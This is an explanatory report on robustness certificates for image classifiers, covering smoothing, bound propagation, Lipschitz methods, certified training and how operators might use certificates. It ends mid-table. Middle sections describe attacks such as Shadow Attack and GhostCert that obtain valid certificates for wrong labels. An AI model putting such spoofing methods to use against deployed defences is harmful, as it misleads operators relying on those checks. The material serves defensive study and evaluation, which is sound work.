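# How Robustness Certificates Should Be Used to Secure Deployed Models

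## What is a robustness certificate, and what is being asked about its use?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers developed these proofs as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. A certifier is the program or procedure that computes certificates, and the certified radius is the distance that a certificate covers.

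Certifiers have improved steadily for about a decade, but practitioners have not widely adopted them, as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) observed. One reason is that nobody has settled what an organisation should do with a certificate. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) lists that question first among six open problems for the field.

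### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An image classifier that correctly labels a photograph "panda" may switch to "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise that no human viewer would notice. Similarly, Mangal and colleagues describe a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" and that a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". Attackers have also used physical objects, such as patches that make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit, or spectacles that fool face recognition. Such changes are fairly easy to find. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use much the same procedure on the input to increase them.

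For years researchers answered each new attack with a new defence, and stronger attacks broke most of those defences. The best-known defence that has held up is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. It helps, but it doesn't prove that the model will resist attacks the developers did not try. A certificate covers every possible change to the input within its radius, including changes no known attack would find.

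That guarantee holds only under a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and want. Most work on certificates assumes that the attacker can alter the input in any way, as long as the total change stays within a limit called the perturbation budget. To measure the change, researchers treat an input as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel's red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

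Two measures of distance between such lists dominate the literature. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, however many other numbers changed too. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps, or 1,000 values by 8. An l2 budget therefore lets an attacker make a few large changes or many tiny ones. An l-infinity budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than one step.

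Neither norm describes real attackers well. Slightly rotating an image changes almost every pixel by a large amount without changing the image's meaning, so a rotated image usually lies far outside any realistic l2 budget. Mangal and colleagues concede that critics find the assumption of a norm-bounded attacker too weak, because real attackers need not respect the limit, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input. They defend robustness to such an attacker as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails against tiny changes can hardly be safe against less restricted attackers.

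### What a certificate states

Let F be a classifier, x an input and r a distance. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs in the chosen norm. Somewhere beyond x lies the nearest input that the model labels differently. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to that input, and it is often a good deal smaller than the true distance.

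A sound certifier never issues a false certificate. A complete certifier also settles every case, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, so when one fails to produce a certificate, the model may still be robust at that point. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiers, that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a short formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

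The definition depends only on F, not on the true label. A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong, so an input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. A valid certificate for a wrong label on an adversarial example is called a spoofed certificate. In laboratory tests, where the correct labels are available, researchers measure correctness and stability together using certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies out to r.

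### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a smoothed classifier, which answers by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues developed the version that became standard, and its certification works as follows.

1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma). Make a small number of copies of the input, 100 in their experiments, and add random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise of that size to every number in each copy.
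2. Run the copies through the ordinary classifier and note the most common answer. This is the candidate label.
3. Make a much larger batch of noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often the classifier gives the candidate label.
4. From that count, compute a cautious lower estimate of the label's true share of the vote, pA. The remaining share serves as an upper estimate, pB, for the runner-up.
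5. If pA is above one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, which means declining to answer.

The radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. Suppose σ is 0.5, the leading label gets 90 per cent of the votes and the runner-up gets 10 per cent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

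A vote among noisy copies can prove something about inputs nobody tried because a small shift in the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The certifier has only the vote shares, so it must allow for the worst classifier that could have produced them. Cohen and colleagues show that, for two classes, this worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift. Against that classifier, the leading label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) after a shift of length d, and it stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any other classifier with the same vote shares keeps at least this share for the leading label. No larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone.

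The vote share is an estimate, so the radius it supports depends on the number of copies sampled. In the same example, with σ at 0.5 and 90 per cent of the copies agreeing, a sample of 100,000 copies supports a radius of about 0.63 at 99.9 per cent confidence, while a sample of 100 supports only about 0.38. Sampling also limits the radius, which cannot exceed roughly 1.9 at this noise level even if all 100,000 copies agree.

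The norm used in a certificate matters as much as the size of the radius. A standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by one step out of 255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, moves the picture an l2 distance of about 1.5. No viewer would see the difference, but the changed image lies well outside a certified l2 radius of 0.64.

Smoothing is attractive largely because it treats the model as a black box. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the certificate as a function of the class probabilities alone, so the network's design and size do not enter into it. But most models handle noisy inputs badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful radii usually require a model trained on noisy data, which makes training take more computation, lowers ordinary accuracy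 and rules out certifying an off-the-shelf model as it is. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best classifier of Cohen and colleagues for radius 0.5 classified 67 per cent of all test images correctly and certified 49 per cent of all test images at that radius. For radius 3.0 the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

The other drawback is computation. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours. The work splits easily across many processors, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Getting a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the smoothed classifier then abstained on 12 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent with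 10,000 copies.

Park and colleagues propose a way to avoid the repeated sampling that smoothing requires. They train a second network to predict the vote share in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin set once on separate calibration data. On their image benchmarks, certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method. However, ordinary smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, meaning that for each input the chance that the procedure returns a false radius is at most 0.1 per cent. The one-pass method gives a marginal guarantee, which limits the average error rate over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration data. Errors could be concentrated in one unusual kind of input while the average stayed within its limit, and security teams have good reason to care about unusual inputs.

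### Bound propagation

Bound propagation analyzes the network's internal computations instead of sampling its outputs. The certifier replaces each input number with a range, such as all values within 1/255 of the original, and computes layer by layer the range of values each internal unit could take. If the chosen label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer.

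The simplest version uses plain intervals and is fast but loose. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it ignores that the two copies are always equal. Over many layers, these overestimates accumulate until the ranges are useless. Better certifiers track linear relations between units and, when that is not enough, split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. With enough splitting, the method becomes complete for common networks, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

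An annual competition gives a fair picture of what these tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case-splitting on graphics processors, won first place, as it had the year before. Many of the test networks have between a few thousand and a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The largest image classifier, a 2014 design called VGGNet-16, has 138 million, but its 18 test problems shared a six-hour time limit. A malware detection benchmark uses networks of up to 1.5 million parameters and allows about 100 seconds per problem. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, appear as two small image classifiers of under 80,000 parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition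 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two classifiers are about 60 per cent accurate on a simple ten-class task. The tools have 100 seconds to prove that a change of 1/255 per pixel cannot alter a given answer.

Bound propagation therefore suits small networks in fixed roles, such as controllers and sensor models, where an engineer can wait minutes for a proof and wants one that does not rely on random sampling. It works naturally with l-infinity budgets and can also prove properties other than robustness, for example that a predicted component lifetime stays within a sensible range.

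### Lipschitz methods

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that its output can move for each unit of movement in its input. If a developer has a reliable upper limit on L for the function that produces a model's scores, a certificate follows from one ordinary run of the model. For l2 distances the radius is

r = (top score − second score) / (L√2).

If L is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.1, the radius is 0.9/1.41, or about 0.64 again, but this time it requires no sampling and holds with certainty instead of 99.9 per cent confidence.

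A useful L is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid limit, but for an ordinary network that limit is so large that the certified radii are close to zero. Developers therefore build the network from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train it to keep its top scores far apart. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image. In the conventional network, the top score led the second by 10.2, but that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. The network built with a Lipschitz limit had a certified radius of 0.24.

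The constraint lowers accuracy, though by less than it used to. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained Lipschitz-limited classifiers with one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the larger size reached 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1.0 reached 41.0 per cent ordinary and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at that radius. In 2019, smoothing had reached 57 per cent ordinary and 37 per cent certified accuracy at the same radius with a much smaller network, but it used 100,000 runs per image, while the Lipschitz method needs one.

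This family best suits an organisation that trains its own classifier and needs answers in real time. An organisation that has bought a model, or already runs a conventional one, cannot add the property afterwards. Transformers are also an obstacle because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image models.

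### Certifying before and after deployment

How long a certificate takes to compute matters more at some stages of a model's life than at others. Offline certification means computing certificates on test data before deployment. The resulting certified accuracy helps a team compare models or decide whether one is fit for release, and the calculation can run overnight without causing harm.

Online certification means computing a certificate for each input that the deployed model receives. The system can then act on the result, for example by abstaining when it obtains no certificate at the required radius. A fallback, such as a slower model or a human reviewer, must then handle the input, and its capacity limits how often the system can abstain. Certification must also be fast, because two minutes per input is inconvenient in an offline test but unworkable for a mail server or a car. Mangal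 and colleagues conclude that certificates are mainly useful when developers train the model with certification in mind, because the fast methods give useful radii only for such models.

### Two meanings of "certification"

A robustness certificate is a mathematical statement about one model at one input. In business and government, a certificate usually records people's judgement about a whole product or organisation. For example, an auditor certifies that an organisation's way of managing information security meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, and a regulator certifies that an aircraft component is fit to fly.

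The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts to the verification competition because manufacturers need approval from certification authorities and expect to show that their models are robust. Robustness certificates might be evidence in such a review, but they would not be the approval itself, and a buyer who hears that a product uses "certified" AI could easily mistake the certificates for approval. That risk of false comfort is one reason Cullen and colleagues warn that today's certificates may amount to security theatre.

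### The open question

In a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Cullen and colleagues list as their first open question, "How best should certifications be employed to enhance model security?" They raise it because researchers have mostly studied certificates in isolation, whereas real organisations don't rely on a single device for security.

An organisation's security programme is the set of rules, tools, people and checks it uses to manage security risk, and each protective measure within it is a control. For example, a company that receives email attachments might first check the sender's address against a list of known offenders. A machine-learning model then scores the file for signs of malware. Suspicious files go to an isolated computer, where software opens them and records what they do, and an analyst examines any that are still in doubt. Each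 control misses some attacks, and the company relies on the others to catch them. The company also keeps reassessing its risks. Cullen and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 27001 and to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, both of which call for continuous monitoring and reassessment of risk from many directions.

Suppose the malware model returns a certified radius along with its verdict. Cullen and colleagues ask how the other parts of the process should use that radius. The process could show it to the analyst, or use it to make the earlier sender check stricter. They also ask how the radius should enter an overall assessment of risk, both for a single input and for a collection of them, since a hundred attachments with unusually small radii in one morning might be significant where a single one is not. Finally, they ask whether earlier signs of risk should shape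 the certification itself. In the email case, that could mean running a compute-heavy certifier only on files from unknown senders.

Their paper gives no procedure for using certificates. They suggest that a small organisation may need only to record its certificates to satisfy an auditor, while a larger one will need a more careful approach. They say the question has been hard to study because university researchers seldom have access to the risk processes of real organisations, and because a result from one organisation might not hold in another. They think progress will need people from risk management, game theory, psychology and human-computer interaction, as well as those who build certifiers.

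## What does a certificate tell an operator about an input that may have been attacked?

In a laboratory test, researchers know that the inputs are clean and what the correct labels are. The operator of a deployed model knows neither. The operator has an input, the model's label and perhaps a certified radius, and must decide how far to rely on the label without seeing the original input. A certificate cannot reveal whether an attack has taken place, as Cullen and colleagues argue, but a certified radius still limits what an attack could have achieved, provided the operator knows something about the attacker.

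### Clean and attacked inputs can both get certificates

A certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the input, because wrong labels can get certificates too. This follows from the definition, and Theorem 1 in the 2025 position paper states it formally. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so much that it lies well inside the region the model labels "fox". The model labels nearby images "fox" as well, so the certifier correctly reports that the answer is stable.

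The operator also cannot tell what lies beyond the certified radius. If the input is clean, the nearest input that the model labels differently may be an adversarial example. If the input is already adversarial, that nearest input may have the correct label or another wrong one.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a deliberately useless classifier that gives every input the same class with a vote share of 0.75. At a noise level σ of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input, whether or not someone has tampered with it, a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34. On a test with ten equally common classes, the classifier is right one time in ten. Its certificates are all true because its answer never changes, but they don't help anyone judge an input.

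### Was the input manipulated, or did the manipulation fail?

Some researchers infer more from a certificate than Theorem 1 allows. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe a system that certifies every input as it arrives. They write that if the certifier succeeds, the system "can be sure that the input was not manipulated".

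That reading is wrong even when the certificate is valid. If an attacker changes a picture too slightly to affect its label, the certifier may well still issue a certificate for the altered picture. The reading is also wrong when the attacker makes a change larger than the radius and moves the picture into a different region. The abstract of the same paper is more accurate, stating that a certificate guarantees that a certain class of manipulations could not have changed the outcome.

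*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* similarly argues that, under the stated threat model, an operator can trust a prediction certified at a large enough radius, because either the input is clean or the perturbation did not change the prediction. This is correct if "large enough" means at least the attacker's budget, B. Let x be the clean input and x′ the version that arrives, which is within distance B of x. Distance is symmetric, so if the certified radius at x′ is at least B, the certified region includes x. The operator then knows that F(x) = F(x′) without seeing x.

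Some kinds of change are undone by a different kind of change. If an attacker can insert up to five words into a message, the clean message is the received one with up to five words deleted, so the certificate must cover deletions.

The certificate's guarantee for a possibly attacked input depends on B, the assumed limit on how much an attacker could have changed it. The certificate does not measure B, so the operator has to justify it from outside the model. That might be possible where an attacker can only add faint interference to a signal that the operator's own sensor records. It is much harder when strangers upload files, because they can change a file as much as they like, and some files never had a clean original.

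### The budget and the radius must use the same measure

The argument also assumes that B and the radius are in the same norm. Theorem 2 of Cullen and colleagues gives the penalty when they are not. For an input of d numbers and a certificate of radius r_p in the lp norm, attacks measured in the lq norm become possible at distances beyond

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r_p.

"Possible" means only that the certificate no longer rules them out. For an l2 certificate and an l-infinity attacker, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the formula reduces to r/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of about 0.0013, or 0.33/255.

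That is a third of one step. The certificate covers a one-step change to any 16,256 of the values, about 11 per cent of them, but not to all of them. Covering an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which is common in research, would take an l2 radius of about 12.2, far beyond the limit of roughly 1.9 for smoothing with σ at 0.5.

Converting an l-infinity certificate to an l2 one also gives a weak guarantee. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers changes of up to 8 steps in every value, but it guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.03, because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into a single value. An operator who knows that attackers can alter every pixel slightly should therefore use a certifier built for that kind of change.

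### An unchanged label can still be wrong

If the operator has a sound bound on the size of the attacker's perturbation, in the right norm, and the certified radius exceeds that bound, then the attack did not change the model's label. The model may still have mislabeled the clean input.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* shows how common this is when nobody attacks. It reports results for randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on 2,048 ImageNet photographs, using two models. One is ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on noisy pictures, and the other is a larger vision transformer behind a program that removes noise. The first row of the table covers every image for which the smoothed model gave an answer. The last column for each model is calculated from the other two.

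| Minimum radius | ResNet-50: certified | ResNet-50: certified and correct | ResNet-50: wrong, as a share of certified | Transformer: certified | Transformer: certified and correct | Transformer: wrong, as a share of certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% | 91.8% | 59.4% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
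| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

At a radius of 0.5, about one in eight of the ResNet's certified answers was wrong, compared with one in four of the transformer's. The transformer certified more images, and more of them correctly, but its certificates were less reliable evidence of a correct label. For both models, the share of mistakes fell as the radius rose, so a large radius is some evidence that the label is right on a clean input, but an attacker can exploit anyone who relies on that pattern.

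An unchanged label can also be wrong because a change within the radius can alter what the input shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a model certified to give the correct label for 87 per cent of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 (an l-infinity limit), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then altered images within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

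The model's labels matched those of human labellers on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program, but on 12 per cent of those altered by hand, about what guessing would achieve. The model kept its answer, as the certificate guaranteed, even when the changes had turned the image into a different digit.

For now, this problem is confined to simple data and very large radii. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved such strong robustness. They also replaced the main object in two ImageNet photographs with a piece of fruit, which required l2 changes of 19 and 22, more than ten times the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ 0.5. So on photographs, the model's ordinary mistakes matter far more than this problem. If certifiers improve a great deal, operators will need to check whether a certified radius is too large for the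 task.

### What a minimum radius buys

An operator who cannot specify an attacker's perturbation budget can still require a certified radius of at least some threshold T before accepting the model's answer. This rule has a provable effect on attackers.

Suppose the model gives the clean input x the correct label, "dog". An attacker changes x to x′, the model labels x′ "fox", and the certified radius at x′ is at least T, so the system accepts the answer. The model must then label every input within T of x′ "fox". Since it labels x "dog", the attacker must have moved the input by more than T.

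If the clean input had a certified radius of its own, the attacker must move further. Call that radius R. Every input within R of x gets the label "dog", and every input within T of x′ gets "fox". Suppose the distance between x and x′ were R + T or less. Then consider the point on the straight line between them that lies a fraction R/(R + T) of the way from x to x′. It would be within R of x and within T of x′, so the model would have to label it both "dog" and "fox". That is impossible, so a successful attack must satisfy

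‖x′ − x‖ > R + T.

*A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) states the standard geometric step as a lemma, that two balls are disjoint exactly when the distance between their centres is greater than the sum of their radii. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves the case of equal radii, where two inputs certified at radius ε with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. With randomized smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being false, so the bound on the distance can be false too.

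Going by the ResNet-50 figures above, a system with T at 0.5 would accept about 55 per cent of clean images and leave the rest to a fallback. It would classify 48 per cent of all clean images correctly, compared with 60 per cent without the rule. For each of those correctly classified images, R is at least 0.5, so an attacker would have to move the image by more than 1.0 to get a wrong label accepted. Without a minimum radius, the guarantee for the same images is only 0.5.

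Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that this trade-off is nearly general. If a classifier is robust at distance ε/2, rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2 gives a system that resists attacks up to ε, but the system's accuracy on clean inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If a certifier fails to prove robustness for some inputs that are robust, the system will reject still more. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that with enough computation one could turn a detector that works up to ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. When he applied this test to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. An operator should therefore doubt claims that some other detector gives the same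 protection without rejecting as many clean inputs.

The rule is limited in practice because the operator knows T but not R. Finding R would require the clean version of the attacked input, which the operator never sees. Certifying test data before deployment shows how R is distributed, so the operator can say how much protection a typical input has, but not how much a particular attacked input had.

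The bound also applies only to inputs that the model labels correctly when they are clean. In the ResNet-50 test, the model mislabeled about 7% of clean images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. An attacker who can choose the image could look for one of these and send it unaltered.

The third limit is that a change of size R + T may look very small to a person. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, an l2 change of 1.0 alters each value by about two-thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Real attacks need changes somewhat larger than the certified minimum. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used an attack guided by a smoothed model's own certificates to look for the smallest changes that make the model give a wrong label with a certificate of any size. On ImageNet with σ at 0.5, the attack succeeded on 63 per cent of images with a median change of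 1.14, typically more than twice the certified radius of the clean image. Even that change averages less than one step per value.

### Spoofed certificates

An altered input that has only just crossed into the wrong region has a tiny certified radius, so an operator who sets any sensible minimum radius would reject it. An attacker who wants a large radius has to push the input deeper into the wrong region while keeping the change hard to notice.

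*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) was the first paper to show that an attacker can produce an input that receives both a wrong label and a large certified radius. Most earlier attacks kept a change inconspicuous by limiting its size in some norm. The paper's Shadow Attack instead discourages features that people notice, such as rough texture and shifts in colour. The resulting change can be a smooth, shadow-like darkening or lightening that is very large in l2 distance. The attack also looks for changes that make the classifier give noisy copies of the altered picture the same wrong label, because that agreement produces a large radius.

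On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the spoofed certificates had larger average radii than the certificates for natural pictures at all four noise levels tested. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.65 for attacked pictures and 0.47 for natural ones. ImageNet was harder to attack, with about equal averages at σ = 0.25 (0.31 for attacked pictures and 0.30 for natural ones) and a lower average for attacked pictures at σ = 0.5 (0.38, against 0.61 for natural ones).

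Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked models certified by bound propagation, showing that the problem is not limited to smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with certificates for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, about 33 per cent of attacked images received both a wrong label and a certificate. Only about 28 per cent of natural images received both a correct label and a certificate.

Shadow Attack needed big changes to the image, which left open whether a spoofed certificate would always come with visible damage. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this question. Its attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of an image that matter most to the model's decision, and follows the outlines of objects so that the edges of the change look natural. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the model's design, its parameters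 and the level of smoothing noise.

They tested three smoothing-based defences: a single ResNet-50, three ResNet-50s with averaged scores, and DensePure, which removes noise from the picture before passing it to a large transformer. For each combination of model and noise level, they selected 100 ImageNet pictures that the defended model had labelled correctly and certified. They then set l2 limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the change, and ran Shadow Attack on the same pictures for comparison.

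When any wrong label would do, GhostCert obtained a certificate for one on nearly all pictures against the group of three networks with σ at 0.25, while Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40 per cent. Against DensePure, GhostCert succeeded on 30 to 100 per cent of pictures, depending on the setting, and Shadow Attack on 30 to 65 per cent. Vo and colleagues conclude that DensePure remains the most effective of the three defences. Obtaining a certificate for a wrong label chosen in advance is harder. GhostCert still did so on over 80 per cent of pictures against the group of networks at σ 0.25, compared with just over 20 per cent for Shadow Attack, but its success fell at higher noise levels.

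The spoofed radii were often as large as those of the original pictures. On average, they approached or exceeded the originals against the single network with σ at 0.5 or 1.0, but stayed below them against the group of networks with σ at 1.0. More noise therefore helps the defender somewhat, though it also lowers ordinary accuracy.

When an attack failed to produce its chosen label, the model often abstained. Against the single network with σ at 0.5, GhostCert caused abstention on 84 per cent of pictures with a change of size 2, 68 per cent at size 4 and 45 per cent at size 10. Abstention fell as the changes grew because larger ones more often produced the chosen label. The effect depended heavily on the noise level. With σ at 0.25, abstention did not pass 20 per cent at any size, and with σ at 1.0 a change of size 2 caused abstention on only 8 per cent.

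Vo and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to choose the more natural of two altered pictures, one from GhostCert and one from Shadow Attack. Workers saw ten such pairs for each size of change, including one pair to check their attention. They preferred GhostCert's picture 74 per cent of the time at size 2, 69 per cent at size 4, and between 58 and 62 per cent at sizes 6 to 10.

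This is evidence that GhostCert's pictures look better than Shadow Attack's, most clearly when the change is small. The workers compared two altered pictures, so the result doesn't show whether people can tell GhostCert's pictures from the originals. The study also didn't measure how well a reviewer would do with one picture and no original beside it, which is a harder job than the workers had.

### Why ranking inputs by radius can mislead

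Two published examples are consistent with the derivation. In the first, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40, and GhostCert changed it by 4 to obtain a certificate of 1.23 for the wrong label. The minimum possible change was 0.40 + 1.23, or 1.63. In the second, the original radius was 0.58, the spoofed radius was again 1.23, and the change was 6, against a minimum of 1.81. The certificates are all still valid, as Vo and colleagues stress, because each picture is surrounded by others that receive the same label.

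The first example also shows that a provable minimum change can be much smaller than a visible one. A change of size 4 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by fewer than three steps out of 255. Concentrated in a tenth of the picture, it would alter each value there by about eight steps. The rule sets a minimum l2 distance, and on large pictures an attacker can reach that distance with small changes to each value. The bound is useful only if the operator has some reason to believe that attackers cannot make changes of that size.

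Suppose the operator receives both pictures and sends the one with the smaller radius to a human reviewer. The reviewer gets the clean picture, at 0.40, and the operator treats the attacked one, at 1.23, as about three times as safe. Any threshold T low enough to accept the clean picture also accepts the attacked one. A threshold above 1.23 would exclude the attack, but it would also reject most legitimate inputs, since fewer than half of the clean images in the ResNet-50 test above reached even 0.75.

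Ranking inputs by radius has some value because attackers who seek the smallest possible change produce inputs close to the model's decision boundary, where radii are small. Shadow Attack images on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 also had smaller radii on average than natural images. Cullen and colleagues accept that an operator might compare risks this way, but they call it a heuristic with no theory behind it. Ranking works against attackers who don't know about it or can't make a larger change.

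They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on at present. Even that needs care, because certifiers also fail to certify many clean inputs. The smoothed ResNet-50 abstained on 21 per cent of unaltered photographs. Suppose that one input in 100 is an attack, and that the certifier abstains on 84 per cent of attacks, as in GhostCert's best case, and on 21 per cent of clean inputs. An abstention then raises the chance that the input is an attack from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. That could justify a second look at the input, but blocking the sender would need other evidence.

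## What are certificates good for before a model is deployed?

Before deployment, a development team has unattacked inputs and their correct labels, which an operator lacks. The team can count only the certificates for correct predictions, so spoofed certificates don't arise. It can also wait hours for a result, and it can still change the model.

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is "primarily useful within the certified-training paradigm", in which developers can still change the model and train it so that a fast certifier can later prove its robustness. The alternative is post hoc certification, in which a team takes a finished model and proves what it can. Fast certifiers give loose bounds on such a model, and the team cannot retrain it to tighten them. Complete certifiers avoid this looseness but are slow. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which these tools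 took up to five minutes per input and settled at most 80 per cent of cases on a small image network.

Newer evidence supports them, at least for image classifiers. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network with adversarial training alone. The certifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved robustness for none of the first ten test images. With certified training, the same design had a certified accuracy of 65 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value.

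### How certified training works

Ordinary training reduces a model's loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind the others. Robust training tries to reduce the largest loss that any change within the perturbation budget could cause. Nobody can compute this worst-case loss exactly for a network of useful size. Adversarial training instead uses the loss that an attack finds, which is too low if the attack misses a worse change. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

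With interval bounds, the simplest kind of bound propagation, each training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the lowest and highest score that each label could get if the training image changed within the budget.
2. Assume the worst combination, in which the correct label gets its lowest score and every other label gets its highest.
3. Compute the loss from those scores.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that loss.

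The usual loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), where s_y is the correct label's score and the sum is over the scores sᵢ of the other labels. Suppose there are two labels, and on the unaltered image the correct one scores 3.0 and the other 1.0, so the loss is 0.13. An attack changes the scores to 2.6 and 1.4, which raises the loss to 0.26. The interval bounds guarantee scores no worse than 2.2 and 1.9, which give a loss of 0.55. The true worst-case loss is therefore between 0.26 and 0.55. Any upper bound on the loss below ln 2, about 0.69, proves that the correct label stays ahead throughout the allowed range.

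Training on the interval bound alone constrains the network too much and hurts its accuracy, so current methods mix the bound with an attack-based loss and give the bound a small weight. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced the weight, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Because the mixed loss is not an upper limit on the worst-case loss, training alone does not prove the model robust, and the team must run a certifier on the finished model.

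### What it costs in accuracy

Melis and colleagues trained each certified model to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design, so their results show how much performance the models lost by being made certifiable. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Task and l-infinity budget | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
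|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified training | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
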